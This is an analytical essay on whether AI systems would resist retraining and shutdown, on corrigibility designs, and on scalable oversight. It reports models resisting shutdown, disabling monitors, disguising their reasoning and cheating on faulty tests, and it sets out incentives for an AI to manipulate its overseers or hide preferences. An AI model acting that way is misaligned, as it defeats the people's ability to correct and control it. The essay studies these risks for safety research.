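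Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their values won't change, which limits how well his results apply to retraining. Unlike Tarsney, Gallow models a threat to an agent's values.

### Goals drawn at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. If she makes a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. But when one choice leads to another, she tends to prefer keeping her desires.

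In his main example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or she can adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Her present desires give a value to each of three results: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If these values are independent draws from the same distribution, each has a one in three chance of being the highest. Sia keeps her desires if either of the first two is highest, so the chance that she keeps them is two in three. This holds even though she might like having her desires changed.

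Gallow concludes that desire preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He also finds a tendency to favour options that allow more choices later, but no general tendency to seek survival, resources or greater intelligence. A bias towards an action may not make that action likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

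These results depend on which goals one averages over. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random, but he notes that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular desire. Training often produces goals that developers didn't intend, but these tend to resemble what the developers rewarded. The coin-collecting agent, for example, learned to go to the coin's old position because going there had been rewarded during training.

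Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a similar objection to a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem covers all the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the states it could reach. Most of them make it best to stay on, because staying on leads to many states while shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmailing and murdering her to his options, most ways of shuffling his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

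He also shows that the result depends on how we describe shutdown. Suppose we replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. A defender of the theorem might answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike. But if so, the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent wants, even in the original case.

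### From "useful" to "pursued"

Thorstad's other main criticism is that Bostrom's definition conflates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals with the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predictions of catastrophe depend on the further claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad examines leading arguments for this claim and finds that none establishes it.

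He is right that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. In the worked example, an agent's scruples are part of the cost *c*, and strong enough scruples can make resistance a bad choice at any value of *p*. But an agent can resist retraining with far less power than it would need to disempower humanity. For example, it could defeat its developers' attempt to correct it by hiding a preference until they release it. Scruples that would stop it from committing a serious crime might not stop it from telling one small lie.

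As further evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is fair evidence that models trained on human writing don't interpret goals absurdly literally. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do, because models' descriptions of themselves are often inaccurate and the answer had no consequences.

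### A system that cares about human welfare

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that even a system whose goal was human welfare would have a reason to resist being overridden. Let *X* be what an agent expects to achieve if nobody ever overrides it, *v* the probability that someone does, and *L* the average loss if they do. The agent then expects to achieve *X* − *vL*. If *X* is 100, *L* is 95 and *v* is 0.1, it expects 90.5 units. Reducing *v* to 0.02 would raise that to 98.1. The calculation is the same whether the units measure paperclips or human happiness.

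Killing everyone would defeat a goal of human welfare, but the agent could lower *v* without harming most people, by making itself indispensable or by influencing the few engineers and officials who can override it. People would still have an override but would never use it. Suppose the agent's goal is to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, and 1,000 people out of eight billion can override it. Even if its manipulation ruined the lives of all 1,000, total welfare would fall by only about one part in eight million.

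This reasoning depends heavily on how the goal counts welfare. If living under a system that nobody will overrule is bad for everyone, the total loss across eight billion people may well outweigh the gain. If the goal forbids manipulation outright, the number of victims makes no difference.

Clark also assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes may gain more from their interventions than it loses. In that case *L* is negative, and the agent has a reason to keep the override. Some designs for correctable systems try to make use of this incentive.

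Clark concedes that even when all these conditions hold, the argument gives "an incentive, not a prediction", because it doesn't show how strong the incentive is. In the example, lowering *v* gains the agent 7.6 units. If doing so also loses the agent 20 units, it is better off leaving its overseers alone.

### Which assumptions current models meet

The case for goal preservation depends on the system caring about what happens after the change. If its goal concerns only today's task, retraining it next week does not set back that goal. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources first would only delay the milk. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, says that long-term investments are worth less to agents with short time horizons or goals that take few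 resources to fulfil.

It is unclear whether current models meet this assumption. They often work on separate tasks and usually remember nothing between them unless developers give them a memory. Models do rank imagined outcomes in the distant future, but that isn't good evidence that they would give up anything now to bring those outcomes about. Even an unintended goal may be short-term. If the late version of o3 wanted only a high score on its current task, it had no reason to care what later versions would want.

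A system also needs a preference stable enough to protect. Models have some stable preferences, such as ranking lives above money, but their finer rankings often change with the context. If a model ranks one outcome above another only when it is writing school essays, it isn't clear which ranking it would defend. Omohundro expected systems to remove inconsistencies as they improved themselves, because inconsistent preferences are easy to exploit. Tarsney is sceptical that such pressures make every highly optimised agent consistent. But one firm preference could be enough for a system to resist retraining, even if its other preferences are inconsistent.

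Finally, the system has to plan across situations. It must realise that developers may retrain it, foresee how retraining would affect its behaviour elsewhere, and find something it can do now in response. Current models have much of this ability. They know a lot about how developers train models, and they can carry out multi-step deceptive plans, as the agent did when it set up a second agent to argue with the GitHub maintainer. In some experiments, models have acted to protect their values from retraining, which suggests that all three assumptions can hold at once in at least some settings.

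### Losing control without a private aim

The inequality in the worked example doesn't depend on where the goal came from. Suppose the 100 units measure progress on a job that people assigned, and the agent will achieve only 5 if they interrupt it. Resisting becomes the better option at the same value of *p*. The agent must prefer to finish the job, but people may have intended that preference, and the agent need not have endorsed or chosen it.

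An agent can also cause harm before anyone tries to stop it. In the security incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, models recklessly pursued tasks people had given them and showed no sign of having aims of their own. So even if developers could prove that a system had only the final goals they gave it, they would still need to limit what it could do to pursue them.

Unintended preferences make the problem worse. An assigned task usually ends, but a final goal that nobody intended may have no end point, which gives the system more to lose from any change. Developers are also more likely to try to change a goal they never wanted, which creates more occasions for conflict. If they don't know the goal exists, they can't easily judge how much the system would lose by giving it up or how hard it might try to keep it.

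## Whether a system with preferences can accept correction

An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to let them overrule it. Many goals give an agent no such reason, so researchers have tried to design systems that accept correction anyway. They call a system corrigible if it doesn't work against correction, retraining or shutdown. A corrigible system can still have preferences, much as an employee can think a decision is wrong and still carry it out. Several designs are corrigible in theory, but each relies on an assumption that may fail in a system whose preferences came from training.

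### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term for an agent that tolerates or helps with outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it stays correctable as it changes itself or builds other agents. To make the problem manageable, they studied an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions:

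- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent a press.
- It does not press the button itself or try to bring a press about.
- Any agents it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A program that can't think about its shutdown button can easily meet the conditions about pressing it. Those conditions become hard to meet when an agent can consider disabling the button, persuading people not to press it, or building a helper without one.

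If we penalise an agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button but it still wants to avoid correction, it has a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to build a system that runs this search, even if we expect the search to fail. They want an agent that has no incentive to resist correction.

### Paying an agent to shut down

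Another simple idea is to make shutdown valuable to the agent. Suppose it expects 100 units of value if it carries on working, and *h* units if someone presses the button and it shuts down. There is an even chance of a press. For 5 units, the agent can make sure that nobody presses the button, or that somebody does. Its options are worth:

- leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5*h* = 50 + 0.5*h*
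- preventing a press: 100 − 5 = 95
- causing a press: *h* − 5

If *h* is below 90, the agent does best by preventing a press. If *h* is above 110, it does best by causing one. It leaves the button alone only in between, and that range shrinks as the agent loses less by manipulating the button. If it loses 1 unit, *h* has to lie between 98 and 102. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that for any given way of preventing a press, even one that loses the agent units, a low enough reward for shutdown makes it worthwhile, and that a high enough reward does the same for any given way of causing a press.

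Rewarding an AI too much for shutting down can be as dangerous as rewarding it too little. An agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach its off button might do something harmful to make people press it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) still argues for building AI that seeks its own shutdown. If such a system escaped its developers' control and reached the button, it would shut itself down, and the developers would learn that it had a dangerous ability. Goldstein considers the risk of manipulation less serious than Soares and colleagues do. But to get any work out of the system, developers have to keep the button out of its reach for a while, and during that time provoking them may be its easiest way to get shut down.

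Setting *h* to exactly 100 works only until circumstances change. If the agent wins a lottery and can now achieve much more by carrying on, it has a reason to protect itself again. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI guarded by someone with a finger on a detonator, and noted that a very intelligent AI would only have to take control of the detonator or the guard. He proposed making the AI indifferent instead. Soares and colleagues analyse a version in which the reward for shutdown is always equal to what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. They prove that this agent won't give up anything, however little, to change the chance of a press.

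Unfortunately, the system won't sacrifice anything to keep its shutdown button working either. If it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the button would take an extra minute, it will leave that feature out.

The adjustment also rewards the agent for rigging when the button is pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 units if there is no press. The rule gives it the same 10 if there is a press, so it expects more with the arm than without it and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve this, but they expect the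 neglect of shutdown in new machines to be harder to fix.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine whose goal is to satisfy its user's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. It therefore treats her decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

Suppose the machine believes that an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. If she knows what the action is worth to her, its options are worth:

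- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because she will stop the action only if it is bad. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, she will sometimes block a good action or allow a bad one, and deferring is worth

0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4*e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*.

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* is 0.4, so the machine does better to act without her if she is wrong more than 40% of the time.

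The 0.4 comes from a general rule. If the machine thinks the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, where *e* is her chance of error. Deferring is better when *e* < 1 − *p*, that is, when she is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. A machine that is 99% sure will therefore defer only to someone who errs less than once in 100 decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine that is certain about what its user wants has no reason to defer unless she always decides correctly.

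"The Off-Switch Game" argues that a machine shouldn't always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own shouldn't offer her an off switch. The paper also models people who are more reliable when more is at stake. With one setting of its formula, a person gets decisions worth 10 units wrong about 12% of the time and decisions worth 1 unit wrong about 45% of the time. A machine that is equally unsure about an important decision and a trivial one would then have more reason to defer on the important one.

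People can also seem less reliable than they are. Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Someone who can't compare the two answers but has to choose may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes she always has a definite preference will treat this inconsistency as error, which gives it less reason to defer to her.

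A more serious limit is that deferring benefits the machine only if it wants what its user wants. Suppose it wants only paperclips, and the action would make ten. If it acts at once, it gets ten, and if it defers, it gets ten only if the user agrees. Her decision gives it a lot of information about what she wants, but that doesn't help it predict how many paperclips the action would make. A machine with a settled aim of its own therefore gains nothing by deferring, and the four-step argument is about that kind of machine.

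Uncertainty does not guarantee that a system will accept correction either. Soares and colleagues imagine a system whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be very unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and study the question carefully, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. As Clark notes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that could learn what people want in some other way might prefer to disable its off switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

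### Designs that do not need shared aims

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a theorem about agents whose aims may differ from their users' aims. Roughly, such an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the button pressed. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley proposes building agents with *incomplete* preferences, which prefer some outcomes to others when they would run for the same length of time in both, but have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one.

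Having no preference between two things is different from liking them equally. Someone who likes two job offers equally will take whichever one adds £100 to the salary. Someone who can't compare a career in music with one in law may still be unable to choose after the music job adds £100. Similarly, Thornley's agent wouldn't give anything up to run longer, however much more it could achieve in the extra time.

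Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thornley and his colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button made the run longer. The agents learned to choose between run lengths almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that this can waste many coins. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, an ordinary agent would collect 100, but an agent that picks each half the time collects 50.5 on average. Developers can avoid much of this waste by setting the length of each run themselves, since the agent loses coins only when it is free to choose.

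The design assumes that agents resist shutdown because they want more time. Retraining can change an agent's goal without shortening its run, so the method may not cover retraining unless developers treat every change of goal as the end of a run. Another problem, raised in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), is that the agent takes its survival for granted when it compares long runs. It may therefore plan as if it were sure to survive a shutdown command, even if its chance of surviving is tiny.

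Hudson's method modifies almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts correction. It first lets the agent refuse corrections without penalty, so that the agent has no reason to try to prevent them otherwise. It then scores each action by how well the agent would expect to do under the original goal *if it refused*, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose a robot is crossing a room to reach a target worth 10 units. On the direct route there is an even chance that someone will ask it to shut down. It can also make a detour, costing 2 units, to press a button that blocks such requests. With a bonus of 1, the scores are:

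| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there and accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Block requests first, and refuse any | 8 | 8 |
| Block requests first, but accept any | 8 | 9 |

The robot does best by refusing requests under its original goal, but under the transformed goal it does best by taking the direct route and accepting any request, as its developers want. It gains nothing by provoking a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one comes.

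The agent must care only about the score for its present choice, because caring about future scores would give it a reason to protect its goal. It can still make long-term plans, since each score is a forecast of how well the original goal would be met. The method also requires that every way of preventing corrections, other than simply refusing them, leave the agent at least slightly worse off. To make the agent's creations correctable too, the method needs a list of the actions that would produce uncorrectable agents, but Hudson leaves fully defining those actions to later work.

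Hudson tried the idea on three language models. The models had to write code for tasks they could pass only by exploiting faulty tests, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed that they meant to cheat. When they knew they could disable the monitor and their goal was to pass, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none. They still cheated on about 92% of tasks. Accepting correction gives people a chance to correct a system's bad aims, but doesn't by itself make those aims good. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, so it doesn't show that training could make them hold the transformed goal without being told about it.

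### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single stream of rewards can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down and receive no further reward, or it can tamper with its rewards, which replaces all later ones with a fixed amount more than twice the highest ordinary reward. The environments also contain disasters that people want to avoid but that are wrongly rewarded.

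Suppose ordinary rewards never exceed 1 per step, and the agent values a reward 0.9 times as much for each step it has to wait. It can expect at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from doing its job. If it tampers, it gets more than 2 at every later step, for a total value of over 18, so tampering is worth more to it than either working or shutting down.

The theorem covers agents that maximise a single expected total. It rules out a reward that succeeds in every environment of this kind, but a reward could still work where tampering is impossible. Nayebi gets around the theorem by scoring five things separately: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent then adds these up, with weights that prioritise the safety scores.

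For example, if the task score lies between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for permission scores +1 and acting without it scores −1, so with a weight of 7 the agent scores 14 points more by waiting. Acting at once could gain it at most 8 points on truthfulness, 3 on caution and 2 on the task, or 13 in total, so it always waits. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, it waits even for someone who is often wrong. With finite weights, the five scores still add up to one number. People are protected because the task score has an upper limit and can never outweigh the score for deferring.

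The guarantee is weaker when the agent has to learn these scores. In the one-step version, the chance of a failure is at most a constant times the combined error in the learned scores and the agent's planning. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.3, so an agent with a combined error of 0.01 fails at most 2.3% of the time. But the error in the scores is the largest error in any situation, not the average. The agent that went to the coin's old position had learned a score that was accurate throughout its training and badly wrong elsewhere. Nayebi acknowledges that the main remaining problem is covering enough situations in the training data.

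Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. A corrigible agent can do more harm than good if its overseer fails to stop it, and an agent that nobody can stop might do a lot of good. The ranked design avoids net harm if the overseer always intervenes when the agent's plan looks worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself is harmless on average.

It is hard to decide how much weight a system should give to deference. Benavoli and colleagues would give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could make up for ignoring it. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its ability to shut down above all else might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that ability. A finite weight avoids this problem, but a large enough reward could outweigh it unless developers also limit how much the task can be worth.

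The same difficulty arises when a company writes down how its models should behave. The document may rank accepting correction above finishing the job, but training has to preserve that ranking. Nayebi criticises common training methods, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles, for merging every norm into one learned score. Nothing then guarantees that the model will put deference first when it conflicts with doing the task well.

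### Whether shutdown is the right problem

Thorstad questions the need for these designs. People usually raise the shutdown problem to answer the objection that we could switch off a dangerous AI. He argues that this answer requires showing that it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down *when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe*. An agent that keeps working on a maths problem after a shutdown notice doesn't show this.

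Thorstad illustrates the gap with his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference changes once he receives the order. Thornley's theorem concerns an agent's preferences between the outcomes it expects, and Thorstad thinks an urgent request to shut down would change those expectations. The agent would learn that people fear a disaster, and if it cares about their wishes, it would also see disobeying them as bad in itself.

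Thorstad also examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

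In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Giving the models a reason also worked, even when it was that a more capable system would replace them. These results suggest that the models were mostly trying to finish an assigned task under confusing instructions. Less reassuringly, most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions and should normally take precedence. People may also not have time in an emergency to find wording that works.

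Thorstad is right that difficulty in ordinary cases doesn't prove difficulty in catastrophic ones. But solving his narrower problem requires somebody to recognise the catastrophic case. An agent that is confident its plan is harmless may take a shutdown request for a mistake, as the off-switch game predicts. An agent that doesn't care what people want will learn from an urgent request mainly that it has little time left. Thorstad grants that such indifference would undermine his reply, and asks those who expect it to argue for it. Corrigibility is also worth having outside catastrophic cases, because developers need to correct ordinary faults.

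### Alien motives and safe conduct

All these designs specify what the agent should want, but training may produce the strange goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to lead to disaster. Carlsmith (2025) accepts that an AI's drives may well be alien but disputes that disaster follows. He wrote the paper, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, shortly before he joined Anthropic.

He agrees that small flaws could be disastrous in an AI that reshapes the whole future to suit its values. But developers can aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and rejects options such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. To be safe in this way, it has to turn down dangerous options in the situations it actually meets, but it doesn't have to want the same future as people do.

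Suppose one AI cares about honesty, and another cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout its training. The second AI will be dishonest in some imaginable situations, but those may never come up. Image classifiers don't recognise cats quite as people do. Certain altered pictures fool them but not people, yet they still label most new photos correctly. Carlsmith thinks a rule for rejecting actions is more like labelling photos than searching for the most catlike picture possible, which could produce something bizarre if the concept is even slightly wrong.

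Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of optimism by arguing that today's systems may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would have so many more options. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice.

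Carlsmith replies that developers may be able to keep this change small. They could make a system more intelligent only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work. If the system can't tell which tasks are in the sample, a dangerous opportunity needn't look different from the situations it trains on.

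This answers the claim that alien motives must lead to disaster, but it works only if developers actually follow this approach, people can judge the system's work, and the system isn't behaving well just to pass the tests. Carlsmith himself thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives in systems smarter than people. He mainly hopes that systems of intermediate ability will follow instructions about as well as current ones do, and will help find a safer approach.

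He also expects trouble when a system pursues a long-term result under a list of prohibitions. A system forbidden to lie, for example, may find a way to gain power without technically lying. Such a list will help less if the system has many routes to power.

### Whether a system could hold corrigibility as its own

Corrigibility is itself a preference in the sense used here, since it is a stable disposition to allow correction. A system can have this preference without choosing or endorsing it. It could accept correction for years without ever evaluating whether it should, much like Frankfurt's wanton addict, who has no view about which of his desires he should act on.

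The argument for goal preservation also applies to a preference for accepting correction. A system that wanted to accept as much correction as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist retraining that made it less corrigible, even if its developers ordered it. Carlsmith avoids this problem by having the system judge each action only by whether that action follows its instructions. The system would then obey an order now even if doing so meant it would stop obeying later.

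A system that does reflect might find a good reason to accept correction. It could know that training often produces preferences nobody intended, and that the standards it uses to judge its preferences came from the same training. Soares and colleagues would ideally like a system that understands it may be flawed in this way, though they said in 2015 that nobody was close to expressing this formally. But a system that accepts correction only for this reason will stop once it trusts its own judgment more than its overseers'. If it thinks it is right 99% of the time and they are right 95% of the time, then by the calculation in the off-switch game it does better to go ahead without them. It might also try to settle its doubts in ways they would hate, such as Carlsmith's example of scanning a person's brain to find out what that person really wants.

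A system that valued being correctable for its own sake would still have a reason to accept correction as it grew more confident. Whether this preference survived reflection would depend on the system's other values, because it would have to rely on them to question this one. Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that corrigibility is unnatural for an advanced mind, and that intelligent, self-aware agents tend to want to pursue their own ends. We know this tendency mostly from humans, who didn't evolve to accept correction from anyone. Deutsch would say that a truly general mind must be able to reconsider its corrigibility, but such a mind may still decide to remain corrigible.

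Some researchers expect a more capable agent to drop such a preference because it makes the agent's choices inconsistent over time. For example, an agent that refuses to lie now, even though refusing will lead it to tell five lies later, isn't minimising lies in any ordinary sense. Carlsmith replies that the agent's choices at each moment can still be perfectly consistent, and that the disadvantage of being exploitable in this way may be too small to make it change.

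A system's corrigibility seems more likely to change because it conflicts with the system's other aims. A system that cares mostly about how it acts loses little when it is corrected, while one with ambitious long-term aims may lose something it values each time. Developers can reduce this conflict by giving systems short-term aims where the work allows it, as monitoring other AI systems does. But companies will also want systems that pursue results over several years, and the conflict will be greater in those systems.

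## Whether people can oversee a system more capable than they are

Even a system that accepts every correction will keep making a mistake if nobody notices it. To oversee a system, people or the tools they trust have to see the behavior that matters, judge it correctly, and act before it causes serious harm.

When an AI system is more capable than the people overseeing it, they mainly struggle to judge its work. Suppose a system redesigns a city's water supply using chemistry that no engineer understands. Even if it publishes every calculation, the engineers can't tell whether the water will be safe. They may also run out of time if the system carries out its plan faster than they can study it, or miss something important because it produces more than anyone can read.

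A hostile preference, meaning one that leads a system to work against its overseers, mainly threatens their ability to see what the system is doing. An inspector may know more about wiring than an electrician does, but she can't judge faulty wiring that he has hidden behind plaster to save money. A hostile system may also give its overseers misleading reasons or try to stop them from acting.

The third step of the four-step argument combines these threats by assuming a system that is more capable than its overseers and willing to use that advantage against them. Some oversight methods work well against one threat but badly against the other.

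### Checking can be easier than doing

A weaker judge has the best chance of overseeing a more capable system when checking work is much easier than doing it. You don't need to know how to pick a lock to tell that a locksmith has opened your door. A much more impressive example came from mathematics in November 2026.

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed a conjecture in 2008 about polynomials whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. To find the *influence* of a bit, you flip it, square the change in the polynomial's value, and average this over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

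*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*<sub>4</sub> + 0.2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.1*x*<sub>3</sub>

Flipping *x*<sub>4</sub> always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*<sub>1</sub> changes *f* by 0.2, but only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial has a bit whose influence is at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of its values and *d* is its degree. If they're right, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

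Nobody proved this for 18 years. Then a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), using a model that Anthropic had not released, found a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted every step.

Lean's core is a small program that could never have found this proof. It only checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects a wrong step regardless of the author's ability or intentions, so people can use it to check proofs from a system that is more capable than they are or has hostile preferences.

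In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson, who co-authored the conjecture, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had gone through it. Checking by people alone had taken longer with an earlier attempt. In November 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted *Quantum speedups need structure* (2019), which claimed to prove the same conjecture. *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* reports that a reader then found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. Keller and Klein withdrew the paper about three weeks after posting it.

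Finding an answer can be far harder than checking it. Discussing a different proof in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimated that finding it had been hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than fully grasping it. But checking isn't always easier. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one.

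### A checker needs an exact specification

Lean could certify the proof because the conjecture can be stated exactly. People still had to check that the statement in Lean matched the conjecture, but that was far less work than following the proof.

Even a simple specification can leave out something important. Suppose you ask an AI system for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. You also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input. If the proof covers both requirements, you don't need to trust the system that wrote the program.

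Nobody has a specification like this for "acts in our interest". It would have to state whose interests count, how to weigh them, and what to do when people disagree about what is good for them. A checker could confirm that the water plan satisfies a formula, but people would still have to judge whether the formula covers everything they want from a water supply. A more capable system might also find ways to satisfy the formula that nobody considered when writing it.

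Partial specifications are still useful. A company can state exactly that a program must never send customer data outside its network. No single algorithm can decide whether every possible program meets such a requirement, but the company can reject any program that comes without a proof that it complies. This may exclude some good programs, and it protects the company only against the harms it thought to rule out.

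### Debate

When nobody can write a full specification, someone has to use judgment. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways to help a weaker judge evaluate a more capable system. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, called debate, in which two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right.

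Suppose a judge wants to know whether a 300-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices. One debater argues that it does and cites clause 14. The other points out that clause 90 suspends clause 14 for the first five years. The judge now has to read two clauses instead of 300 pages. If the second debater had invented clause 90, the first could have told the judge to look it up.

Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. This may not hold if an argument is so tangled that even an honest opponent can't find the faulty step, or if some false claims are easier to argue for than the truth. The debaters could also cooperate to deceive the judge. Debate therefore protects a judge well against a system trying to win the argument, but less well against two systems that share an aim the judge would oppose.

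### How a gap in ability becomes a chance of success

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how often a weaker overseer succeeds. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard and a usually stronger opponent called Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. Each model received one Elo score for playing the Guard and another for playing Houdini. The Bradley-Terry formula, here written in Elo points, turns these scores, *E*<sub>G</sub> and *E*<sub>H</sub>, into a chance of winning:

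*P*(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

These scores measure skill at one game. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They modelled game skill as staying at a floor while a model's general ability is too low for it to play at all, then rising in a straight line until further ability stops helping. If each point of general ability adds half a point of game skill, and the game is even between models of equal ability, a Guard 400 general points behind is 200 game points behind and wins about 24% of the time.

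A low ceiling can remove a superintelligence's advantage. In one simple game that Engels and colleagues tested, players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. A child who knows this and goes first will beat any superintelligence. The game is a counterexample to the general idea behind Rudnick's premise 5, that the more intelligent side must win. It is unclear how many real oversight problems have a ceiling low enough for people to reach.

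### Step-by-step oversight

A superintelligence might be too far beyond people for them to oversee it directly. Oversight could instead proceed in steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, and if this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Each step is safer because the gap in capability is smaller, but the method works only if every step succeeds.

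Suppose the final system is 800 general points above the first Guard, and each general point is worth one game point. The game also favours the Guard, who would be 400 points ahead against a Houdini of equal general ability. The chances are then:

| Number of steps | Guard's position in each game | Chance of winning each | Chance of winning all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points behind | 9% | 9% |
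| 2 | even | 50% | 25% |
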